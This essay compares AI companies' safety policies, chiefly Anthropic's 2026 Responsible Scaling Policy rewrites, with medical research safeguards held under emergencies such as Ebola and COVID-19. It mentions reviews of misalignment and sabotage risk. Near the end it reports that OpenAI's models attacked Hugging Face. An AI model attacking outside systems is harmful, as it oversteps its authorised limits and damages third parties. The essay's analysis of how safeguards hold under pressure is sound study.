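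Anthropic would be most tempted to cut a safeguard in a close race against a careless rival. Neither requirement to delay would apply in that race, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would be safe.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic version 2, October 2024 | Anthropic version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | Full safeguards | Full safeguards, or a pause | The company's own plan, which asks for less than it recommends to the industry |
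| What changes it | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards |
| Effect of the change | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic must delay until its safeguards are strong enough |
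| If the evidence about rivals is unclear | Full safeguards stay | Full safeguards stay | The company continues with its own plan |

The last row matters most, because companies rarely know what their rivals are doing. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. The older wording required evidence about a rival from anyone who wanted to lower a safeguard, whereas version 3.0 requires it from anyone who wants to invoke a duty to delay. The burden of proof shifted in the same way on the night before the Challenger launch.

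### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 requires more disclosure in return. Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades its own progress. It calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments". Every three to six months it must also publish a Risk Report on its public models and some it uses only internally. The report estimates the overall risk and explains why the benefits justify going ahead. If that explanation depends heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report.

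Outside reviewers must examine a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must receive a nearly complete copy. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they may criticise the company as long as they don't reveal confidential information. These terms are good, but Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether a report meets the two conditions for outside review.

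Anthropic amended the policy four times in the next five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the changes:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Trust request an outside review and gives it approval over the choice of reviewers |
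| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research; requires Anthropic to disclose when it has cut material; guarantees the uncut report to at least 200 employees instead of all ordinary staff |

Some of the changes made the rules stricter, and others loosened them. Version 3.2 strengthened outside review. The new weapons threshold requires that a model be able to replace a world-leading specialist, which is harder to meet than the earlier requirement that it "significantly help". But the threshold now covers weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, while the earlier wording required far more damage.

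The threshold for automated AI research is the most important one because it defines a highly capable model. It requires the pace of AI progress to double. In Anthropic's example, if a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double pace. Since July, the threshold has also required that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster progress. The threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research but other causes slowed it by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

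### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post published the same day. The company had hoped that fixed thresholds would show everyone when a model had become dangerous, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either.

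Anthropic supported a large, longer-running laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. An ethics committee for a drug trial doesn't face this problem, because the drug stays the same while doctors test it. Chris Painter of METR took this as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode", since methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models, and he concluded that society was unprepared. The same facts could therefore support slowing down as well as loosening the rule.

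Anthropic had also expected that governments would recognise the danger and help by the time it reached the higher thresholds, but by 2026 federal policy favoured competitiveness and growth. Some of the planned safeguards seemed beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

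Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily meet them. It deserves credit for rejecting that option, because few outsiders would have noticed the loose definitions. Its remaining argument is the familiar one that a careful company does no good by falling behind careless ones.

These reasons mainly concern competition and the lack of government help. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cited the "rapid advance of AI" and competitors' behaviour as reasons for the company not to bind itself alone. He did not say that superhuman AI was a year or two away, so the rewrite is better evidence of how competition affects a rule than of how belief in short timelines does.

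### Whether Anthropic changed the rule to avoid it

The timing of version 3.0 is grounds for suspicion. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that threshold, but conceded that it was becoming hard to be confident of this. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

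Other evidence suggests that Anthropic didn't rewrite the policy to get Opus 4.6 through. Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas, an employee, who recalled staff discussing something like version 3 in January 2025 and seeing similar drafts at least three months before the release. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although the policy didn't require one. The company seems to have expected a burdensome requirement and removed it before it applied. That is more honest than waiting until the requirement was due, but it still meant the requirement never took effect.

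Williams and Freund write that the old policy gave the company a reason to decide it hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger a pause or very costly safeguards. Removing that penalty should make the company more willing to admit when it has crossed one.

Events in November fit that prediction. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic amended its stock market filing on the 10th to state that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic had made the threshold harder to meet four months earlier. If it had done so just to stay below the threshold, it would hardly have volunteered this.

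METR had come close to the same view in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, against a threshold of 2, and that most of the researchers involved still leaned towards "not crossed". A fixed threshold gives little help when an estimate falls this close to it, which supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguity.

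The admission also triggered weaker requirements than it would have under the old policy. At a comparable point, version 2.2 would have required either security against theft by governments or a pause. Version 3.4 requires ambitious security research, detailed records of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and public reports. It isn't clear that the admission makes outside review compulsory. That duty applies to reports on models that cross the threshold, and Anthropic had said a day earlier that its newest released model did not appear to cross it.

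METR's reviews so far have been voluntary, and their terms have been narrower than the policy promises. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic cut nothing, but readers had to rely on it not to use that right.

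### What a conditional promise is worth

The main objection to these clauses is that a promise matters most when it is hard to keep. A company that is far ahead can easily be careful without a rule. If the rule lapses as soon as a rival gets close, it protects nobody in the situation people were worried about. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, argued to Anthropic's staff that people need to be able to rely on a commitment when the environment is unfavourable.

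Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke its word and that people had relied on it. In an online discussion of the early policy, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some people took jobs at Anthropic, or dropped their objections to it, partly for that reason. Thomas has accepted that the original text and many employees' statements made the policy sound more "ironclad" than it was, and that this deserves criticism.

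Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, and that doing so early was better than waiting until the day it wanted to release a dangerous model. He doesn't argue that it should have kept a bad rule just because it had promised to. But he thinks the company should still lose some trust, and that it should stop using the word "commitment" for plans it can revise, since "intending" would be more accurate.

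Williams and Freund first reacted similarly but became more favourable. They reason that if Anthropic couldn't meet its own standard, it could pause and fall behind; keep the promise on paper and use the exception, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk; or drop the promise, explain why and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third choice, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

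Their own analysis shows what Anthropic gave up, though. If a leading company paused, everyone would see that it took the danger seriously, and governments might act. A Risk Report that describes an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead would have much less effect. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals or to get the board's approval for each model above a certain level. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should have been pushing harder for it.

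Another reason to want binding rules is that they can push a company to do safety work. Anthropic credits its old policy with forcing it to build better filters against help with biological weapons, because it needed them before it could launch a model. Mowshowitz doubts that a list of goals will push staff as hard, though one early result counts against him. Anthropic aimed to find ways round its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined, by 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October. But this goal didn't hold up a launch, so meeting it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a goal and a launch date conflicted.

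### A delay that no rule required

In his critique of version 3, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. In October 2026, after reading the company's stock market filing, he still thought it would not slow down on its own (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

A month later, on 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

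Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. That weakens the claim that a company can't afford to slow down alone, at least when the delay is six weeks.

The delay shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes choose caution without a rule, but not what they would do if a rival were a week behind them and investors objected, which is the situation the old promise was meant for. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, replying in December, still considered the company's standards "woefully inadequate".

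### Where the comparison with the psychologists fails

In both cases, an organisation loosened a rule that was about to constrain it and kept using the language of ethics or safety. But the cases differ too much to judge Anthropic by the APA's history alone.

Hoffman's central charge was that the APA secretly colluded with the government department that benefited from its loose guidance. Anthropic published its new policy with its reasons and a log of changes, and nobody has shown that a government or customer dictated the text. Mowshowitz credits the company with standing up to the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, in a separate dispute. The pressure on Anthropic came mainly from competitors, whereas the APA had no rival association that would have taken its place if it had refused. The APA could have kept psychologists out of interrogations on its own, at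 least on paper, and eventually it did.

The harm also differed. Guantánamo held real prisoners, and rules already prohibited torturing them. Anthropic kept its existing protections but weakened its promises about future ones. The danger those promises address is still a prediction, and experts disagree about which safeguards would be enough, so a company can honestly change its mind about them in a way that a psychologist can't about torture.

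Rule changes are harder to challenge at the AI companies than they were at the APA. The APA's members could force a referendum, and its council could overrule the officials who had written the guidance, although both took years. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The public would bear most of the risk but has no vote on these changes.

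## Medical safeguards that held under urgency

The psychologists' association and the AI companies loosened rules that were about to constrain them. In several medical emergencies, researchers and regulators kept their rules while people were dying. Some lost almost no time, usually because somebody had already prepared. Others accepted a delay, and people still argue about whether it was justified.

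### Ebola in West Africa

The Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 killed more than 11,000 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Doctors had no approved drug or vaccine. Researchers ran formal trials of five treatments. *Integrating Clinical Research into Epidemic Response* (2017), a National Academies review for the US government, concluded that none of the trials had established whether its treatment worked.

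| Treatment | Patients enrolled | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favipiravir | 126 | Earlier patients | Inconclusive |
| Convalescent plasma | 99 | Earlier patients | No clear benefit, but a moderate one was possible |
| ZMapp | 72 | Patients randomly assigned to usual care | Promising but inconclusive |
| TKM-130803 | 14 | A target based on earlier patients | Stopped after 11 patients died |
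| Brincidofovir | 4 | A target based on earlier patients | Abandoned |

Most of the researchers had decided against a randomised control group. The favipiravir team thought it wrong to give a drug to one member of a family and refuse it to another who had arrived at the same time. They also feared that randomisation would deepen local distrust and keep sick people away from the clinics. Because the disease could kill most of its victims, many doctors felt they should give everyone whatever treatment they had.

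The National Academies answered that the trials met the condition of equipoise because nobody knew whether the drugs helped or harmed. They also found that communities accepted randomisation when researchers talked to them early and respectfully. The ZMapp trial, the only randomised one, enrolled patients in all three countries.

The TKM-130803 trial shows what researchers lose without a control group. Eleven of the 14 patients died, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the drug was useless or the patients had been unusually sick. This was because the earlier patients' records didn't include the amount of virus in their blood, which strongly affects survival.

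An inconclusive trial can also do lasting damage. Early favipiravir results in February 2015 suggested a possible benefit, so Guinea's government gave the drug more widely and made it part of standard treatment in 2016. The National Academies pointed out that reversing this would require a better trial, which would have to wait for another outbreak.

*A randomized, controlled trial of ZMapp for ebola virus infection* (2016) tested a mixture of three antibodies. Of the 36 patients who received ZMapp with usual care, 8 died (22 percent), compared with 13 of the 35 who received usual care alone (37 percent). The investigators had decided in advance to call the drug effective only if the data gave at least a 97.5 percent probability that it was better than usual care, and the probability was 91.2 percent. The result was consistent with anything from 36 fewer deaths per hundred patients to 7 more.

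The investigators kept to their threshold and did not declare success, even though ZMapp was the most famous Ebola drug in the world and the result leaned in its favor. Their main problem was that they had too few patients. If ZMapp cut the death rate from 37 to 22 percent, a trial of 72 people had only about a 30 percent chance of showing it by the usual statistical standard. The planned 200 would have raised that chance to about 65 percent, but the epidemic was ending. Planning had started in September 2014, but the first patient did not join until March 2015.

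The National Academies attributed the slow research response partly to contract negotiations and to local ethics boards that lacked the staff and training to handle a surge of proposals. Researchers also spent time arguing about whether to randomise trials. Much of this could have been settled before an epidemic began.

### The PALM trial in Congo

The next large Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018, in a region with armed conflict. Doctors at first gave patients four experimental drugs under a monitored emergency programme. *The Evolution of Medical Countermeasures for Ebola Virus Disease* (Crozier, Britson and colleagues, 2022) describes this programme as a bridge to a trial. The trial, PALM, enrolled its first patient on 20 November, less than four months after the outbreak was declared.

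PALM avoided the hardest ethical objection from West Africa by giving every patient an experimental drug. The researchers compared the other drugs with ZMapp because it had shown a promising result in 2015. They randomly assigned patients to ZMapp, the antiviral remdesivir or an antibody called mAb114, and in January 2019 they added REGN-EB3, which like ZMapp is a mixture of antibodies. They compared patients on REGN-EB3 only with ZMapp patients who enrolled after it was added, because earlier patients or their care might have differed.

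On 9 August 2019, the trial's independent data monitoring board reviewed data on 499 patients and found that REGN-EB3 had met a protocol condition for stopping early, according to NIH's *Independent monitoring board recommends early termination of Ebola therapeutics trial in DRC* (2019). The board recommended giving new patients only REGN-EB3 or mAb114, and the investigators agreed. Anyone assigned to ZMapp or remdesivir in the previous ten days could switch if their doctor approved. The trial had enrolled 681 of its planned 725 patients.

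*A randomized, controlled trial of Ebola Virus Disease therapeutics*, by Mulangu, Dodd and colleagues, reported that 33.5 percent of patients on REGN-EB3 died within 28 days, compared with 51.3 percent of those on ZMapp. For mAb114 the figures were 35.1 and 49.7 percent. Remdesivir did no better than ZMapp. The FDA approved REGN-EB3 and mAb114 in late 2020.

Without PALM's control group, the doctors in Congo might have concluded that mAb114 was nearly useless. If they had given it to everyone, they would have had to compare its 35 percent death rate with the 37 percent among patients who received usual care alone in the 2015 trial. Even with the same drug, ZMapp, the death rate was 22 percent in the 2015 trial and about 50 percent in PALM, presumably because the patients and their care were so different.

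NIH's *Investigational Drugs Reduce Risk of Death from Ebola Virus Disease* (2019) describes how the investigators did all this while the electricity supply kept failing and violent attacks forced them to evacuate staff and patients. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a crisis makes rigorous research impossible. But it had advantages over the West African trials. The outbreak lasted long enough to supply hundreds of patients, several drugs were ready, and one consortium ran a single trial, whereas four teams had run the five in West Africa. PALM couldn't show whether ZMapp was better than usual care, because every patient received an experimental drug.

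Not every trial had a stopping rule of this kind. The 2015 trial of convalescent plasma had no rule for stopping if the treatment proved clearly effective or clearly useless, according to *Design and analysis considerations in the Ebola_Tx trial evaluating convalescent plasma*. Its monitoring board met regularly and could recommend stopping the trial, but nobody had specified how strong the evidence would have to be.

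### How RECOVERY started in nine days

RECOVERY, the British trial that found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine or plasma in hospital patients, began even faster. Martin Landray, one of its leaders, told the BMJ (*RECOVERY trial*) that his team wrote the protocol on a Tuesday in March 2020 and submitted it for ethics approval that Friday. The first patient joined nine days after the team wrote the protocol.

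RECOVERY's investigators could write their protocol so quickly because they were adapting an old one. According to the James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform*, the model was ISIS-2, the heart attack trial that Whitney used in his case against American ethics review. Like ISIS-2, RECOVERY admitted almost any suitable patient, collected little information and mainly measured whether people lived or died.

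Much of the saving came from asking less of busy hospital staff. Oxford Population Health, the university department that coordinated the trial, reports that doctors needed about five minutes to enter a patient's details and receive a random assignment, excluding time for consent. Staff filled in a single follow-up form, and the researchers took much of the remaining data from existing National Health Service records.

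The RECOVERY researchers kept written consent but cut the information sheet to two pages. A legal representative could consent for patients who were too ill to decide. The trial is good evidence that a short form can address Whitney's complaint about long consent forms while respecting Hunter's point that researchers owe it to patients to ask for their consent.

One protocol covered several treatments, as London and Kimmelman recommended. The trial began with four drugs and a usual-care group twice the size of each drug group. The researchers could drop a treatment or add another without starting a new trial.

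Ethics committees and regulators still reviewed the trial, but they put it at the front of the queue. The emergency also led to closer supervision. The independent data monitoring committee met every two weeks, while such committees usually meet every six to twelve months.

The British government's help was just as important. Its chief medical officers wrote to doctors asking them, where possible, to give unproven COVID-19 treatments only in a trial. A national network had already placed research nurses in hospitals. More than 10,000 patients joined at 176 hospitals in about two months.

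Some of what RECOVERY did would be hard to copy. Its first drugs were old ones with known side effects, so the team could skip the early safety studies that a new drug needs. BioPharma Dive reported that the researchers collected no laboratory data beyond the diagnosis, so they couldn't tell how a drug affected the virus or the patient's response to it. Doctors and patients also knew who was getting which drug, though this matters less when the main outcome is death.

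### The dexamethasone result

Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that reduces inflammation. In early 2020 doctors disagreed about whether it would calm the lung damage of COVID-19 or weaken the body's defence against the virus, and many guidelines advised against steroids. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020) compared 2,104 patients who were assigned dexamethasone with 4,321 who were assigned usual care:

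| Breathing support when the patient joined | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen without a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Among patients on ventilators, the drug prevented about one death for every eight treated. It didn't help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them, although chance could explain that difference.

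No doctor could have worked out dexamethasone's effect at the bedside. A doctor who gave it to 50 typical patients would have seen about 11 deaths instead of 13, and patients with mild illness might have done slightly worse. The trial needed thousands of patients to tell the groups apart. It enrolled them between 19 March and 8 June, about as long as the FDA's emergency authorization of hydroxychloroquine lasted.

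The researchers did have to make some decisions during the trial. Nobody knew in March how many patients they would need, so the protocol didn't fix a number. A steering committee chose one later without seeing how patients on the drug were doing compared with the others, so it couldn't choose to stop when the results happened to look good. The researchers also added an adjustment for age when they noticed that the dexamethasone group was slightly older, but they published the unadjusted results as well.

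### A vaccine trial four days into an outbreak

Uganda started a trial even faster. On 30 January 2025, its government declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. On 3 February, health workers gave the first injections in a trial of an experimental vaccine. WHO's *Groundbreaking Ebola vaccination trial launches today in Uganda* (2025) called this speed unprecedented for a randomised vaccine trial in an emergency.

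Most of the preparation dated from a 2022 outbreak that ended before researchers could begin a trial. By then they had trained staff and moved 2,000 vials of vaccine to Uganda. A WHO group had also compared three candidate vaccines and ranked this one first. Gupta (2025) writes in *What it takes to launch a world-first vaccination trial during an outbreak* that the protocols, contracts and ethics clearance were all in place when the new outbreak began. Gupta works for IAVI, the nonprofit developing the vaccine.

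The researchers used ring vaccination, which means vaccinating a patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. In Guinea in 2015, researchers had tested an Ebola vaccine this way by randomly choosing which rings to vaccinate at once and which to vaccinate 21 days later. Nobody in the first group fell ill with Ebola ten or more days after vaccination. Crozier and colleagues give a plausible range of 69 to 100 percent for the vaccine's effectiveness. The design let researchers keep a comparison group while offering everyone the vaccine within weeks.

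The Ugandan trial was far smaller, vaccinating just over 130 volunteers in 17 rings. IAVI (2025) counts 14 cases and four deaths in the whole outbreak, which officials declared over on 26 April. In August Gupta was still waiting for results. With so few infections, it would be hard to show how well the vaccine worked, even in a perfectly run trial. Preparation removed nearly all the delay, but it couldn't make up for the shortage of cases. Researchers may have to combine data from several outbreaks, which they can do only if they use the same protocol each time.

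### The FDA's two-month rule

The American COVID-19 vaccine trials faced political pressure because President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November 2020. The FDA was planning to ask companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for at least two months after the last dose, which no company was likely to have done by then.

The FDA had already told the companies what it wanted, but its formal guidance was waiting for White House approval. On 5 October *The New York Times* reported that chief of staff Mark Meadows and other officials were blocking it, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Sets Stringent Vaccine Approval Standards After White House Reverses Its Block*. The next morning the FDA published the criteria anyway, in the papers for a public meeting of its vaccine advisers (Regulatory Focus, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White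 House*, 2020). The White House cleared the formal guidance later that day.

Trump called the FDA's coronavirus vaccine standards "just another political hit job" in a tweet quoted in Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020). In GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020), two unnamed administration officials said the guidance had only been going through ordinary review, which would still mean that the FDA released its criteria before the review was over.

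The pressure came from the government's election timetable, though the epidemic gave everyone a good reason to want a vaccine soon. The guidance was not legally binding, but the FDA could enforce it by refusing an authorization. The health secretary had delegated that power to the agency and could in principle have taken it back, but publishing the criteria made that much harder to do quietly. Nine vaccine companies had also pledged in September not to apply before they had good evidence of safety and effectiveness, so the White House had no eager applicant to support against the FDA.

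The FDA wanted two months because serious reactions to vaccines, including Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, usually begin within about six weeks. It also wanted at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, because with fewer, a trial would provide little evidence about whether the vaccine prevented severe illness.

The rule delayed Pfizer and BioNTech's application for authorization by at most about eleven days after the first results. The companies announced on 9 November that their vaccine was highly effective, applied on 20 November, once they had the two months of data, and received authorization on 11 December. They had also dropped a planned earlier look at their data after talking to the FDA, so the total delay from caution may have been somewhat longer. More than a thousand Americans were dying of COVID-19 every day by then, and an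 earlier start in nursing homes would probably have saved lives.

The benefit to the country is harder to measure. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September, when many feared that politicians were rushing the FDA. The share rose to 60 percent in November, but that survey came after the first trial results, which would have reassured people whatever the FDA had done about follow-up.

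The rule also had a limit that waiting longer would hardly have changed. Suppose a trial vaccinates 15,000 people and half of them have been followed for two months. If none of those 7,500 has a particular serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,500, at the usual 95% confidence level. Regulators can detect much rarer reactions only after millions of people have been vaccinated, so they also need a way to stop using a vaccine after its rollout begins.

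### Pausing a trial

AstraZeneca paused its vaccine trials worldwide on 6 September 2020 after a British volunteer developed serious neurological symptoms. Johnson & Johnson paused its own trial on 12 October after a participant developed an unexplained illness. Such pauses are routine in large trials. Among tens of thousands of people, some will have strokes or develop nerve diseases by chance within a few months, and investigators have to find out whether the vaccine was responsible before they inject anyone else.

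Reporters disclosed both pauses. The companies then faced questions about how much to reveal, since the details could identify the volunteer. Johnson & Johnson restarted after eleven days. AstraZeneca restarted the British part of its programme after six days, but the American part stayed paused for almost seven weeks, until 23 October, while the FDA examined more data.

The difference between six days and seven weeks shows how much the harm from a pause depends on the people who have to end it. The American AstraZeneca trial did not report its results until March 2021, after the United States had authorized three other vaccines, and the FDA never authorized AstraZeneca's. The pause was one of several reasons. Another was that the company had confused regulators with a dosing error in its British trial. The delay did Americans little harm because they had other vaccines, but seven weeks would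 have done great harm in a country that was depending on this one.

Johnson & Johnson had paused its trial because a 25-year-old man developed a blood clot in a vein that drains the brain. Investigators found no clear evidence that the vaccine had caused it, and the trial resumed. That was a reasonable conclusion from one case, but the following spring doctors recognised the same rare disorder in other people who had received the vaccine. A trial with 22,000 vaccinated people had less than a 10 percent chance of producing even one case, so the investigators were lucky to see one and had no way of knowing what it meant.

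### Pausing a vaccine already in use

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that American clinics stop using the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. After about 6.8 million doses, six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the brain along with low counts of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots.

Officials acted on six cases partly because doctors usually treat clots with the blood thinner heparin, which could make this disorder worse, and doctors needed to know that at once. The pause also gave the agencies time to look for cases that doctors had missed. By 23 April they had confirmed 15 cases, all in women, three of whom had died. The CDC's outside advisers met in public that day and voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume vaccinations. The agencies lifted the pause that evening and added a warning.

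The case for resuming was strong for older people. The advisers estimated that a million doses given to women aged 50 or over would prevent nearly 400 deaths from COVID-19 and cause about one case of the clotting disorder. For younger women, they expected the doses to prevent about six deaths and cause seven cases, a much closer decision. Some of those who voted against resuming wanted a stronger warning for younger women.

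Critics thought the pause was a mistake. The statistician Nate Silver argued at the time that it would frighten people away from vaccines and cause more deaths than the clots. In polls later that month, fewer than half of Americans considered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe. Daily doses of all vaccine brands peaked around the time of the pause and then fell.

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because by mid-April the Americans who were keenest to be vaccinated had mostly had their first dose, so demand would probably have fallen anyway. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine accounted for less than 5 percent of all doses, and most people could get another brand. But it needed only one injection and ordinary refrigeration, which made it useful for people who were hard to reach, such as the homeless, and they had fewer alternatives.

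Defenders of the pause replied that people trust a system more when they see it respond to a danger. That may be true over several years, but polls taken in April were too early to detect it. The agencies also had the milder option of warning doctors about heparin and advising younger women to choose another vaccine, while vaccination continued for everyone else. Several European countries had already set similar age limits for AstraZeneca's vaccine.

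By the spring of 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths, and it limited the vaccine to adults who couldn't or wouldn't take another. This later evidence supports the officials' concern about the first six cases, but it doesn't show whether a complete stop for ten days was the best response.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

An older vaccination campaign had no planned point for deciding whether to continue. In February 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu, and tests showed the strain had spread among other soldiers. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

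The virus did not spread beyond the base, and no pandemic followed. By the summer, months of searching had turned up no other outbreak, but preparations continued and clinics began giving injections on 1 October. About 45 million people had been vaccinated by 16 December, when officials suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome. Later studies estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in all.

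Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg studied the episode for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They criticised officials for deciding more in March than they had to. Production was urgent because factories needed months to make the vaccine, but officials could have waited until the autumn to decide whether to use it. Some advisers had suggested storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared. Officials also did not state in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

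Officials replied that flu might cross the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people, and that vaccine in a warehouse would protect no one. The argument was reasonable in March, but it became weaker with every month without a new case, and no one had the job of reassessing it.

The programme's system for monitoring side effects did work, and health officials stopped the injections within about a month of the first reports of nerve disease. By then nobody was catching swine flu, so there was no benefit to weigh against the risk. In April 2021, by contrast, several hundred Americans were still dying of COVID-19 each day, so a vaccine with a rare side effect could be worth using. How much harm justifies stopping a campaign depends on how bad the emergency still is, so a campaign needs a date for reviewing the emergency as well as a system for detecting harm.

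### Four features of the safeguards

These safeguards can be compared by whether they were written before the crisis, whether the people running them had a stake in speed, whether they could stop the work, and whether the public could see them operate.

| Safeguard | Written before the crisis | Run by someone without a stake in speed | Able to stop the work | Visible to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
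| PALM's stopping rule | No, but before the trial began | Yes, an independent board | Could recommend it | Yes, announced within three days |
| RECOVERY's review and monitoring | Partly, adapted from an older trial | Yes, ethics and monitoring committees | Could refuse approval or recommend stopping | Yes, published protocol and results |
| Uganda's advance approval | Yes | Yes, ethics reviewers | Could refuse approval | Partly, public launch but results slow to appear |
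| FDA two-month rule | No, but before the trial results | Partly, FDA scientists under political superiors | Could refuse authorization | Yes |
| Vaccine trial pauses, 2020 | Yes, standard trial procedure | Partly, companies shared the decision with outside boards and regulators | Yes | Partly, the press reported them first |
| Johnson & Johnson pause, 2021 | Partly, the reporting system and advisory committee existed | Partly, the agencies also promoted vaccination | Could recommend it, and states complied | Yes |
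| Swine flu programme, 1976 | No review point | No, the officials who promoted it also judged it | Yes | Yes |

The feature these safeguards shared most consistently was the power to stop or refuse, although several of the bodies could only recommend a stop and needed others to agree. Most of the safeguards were also at least partly visible to the public, and that visibility may have been decisive for the FDA's rule. Fewer were fully independent. Few of the rules were finished before the crisis, but in nearly every case that held, someone had set the rule before seeing the results it would apply to. The 1976 programme had the power to stop or refuse and some public visibility, but it lacked independence and a rule set before the results were seen.

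Six successes and one failure are too few to show which feature matters most, and the successes were chosen because their safeguards held. The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, which didn't work, for emergency use even though the conditions for authorization had been written years earlier, the agency could refuse or revoke it, and the documents were public.

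## Safeguards at AI companies in 2026

The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine when the epidemic seemed to leave no time for better evidence. In August 2026, however, OpenAI responded to an emergency by slowing some of its work and adding checks. Its models were improving fast and had just attacked another company.

### OpenAI's August pauses

On 6 August, 16 days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI staff decided they could not rule out that an upcoming model called Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in the company's safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI reported the decision the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

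Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has required the company to protect a model that reaches the Critical threshold during development, even if it doesn't plan to release it. Read literally, the rule applies once a model reaches the threshold, but OpenAI applied it to Astra as soon as it could no longer show that the model was below it. The company paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official who said the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

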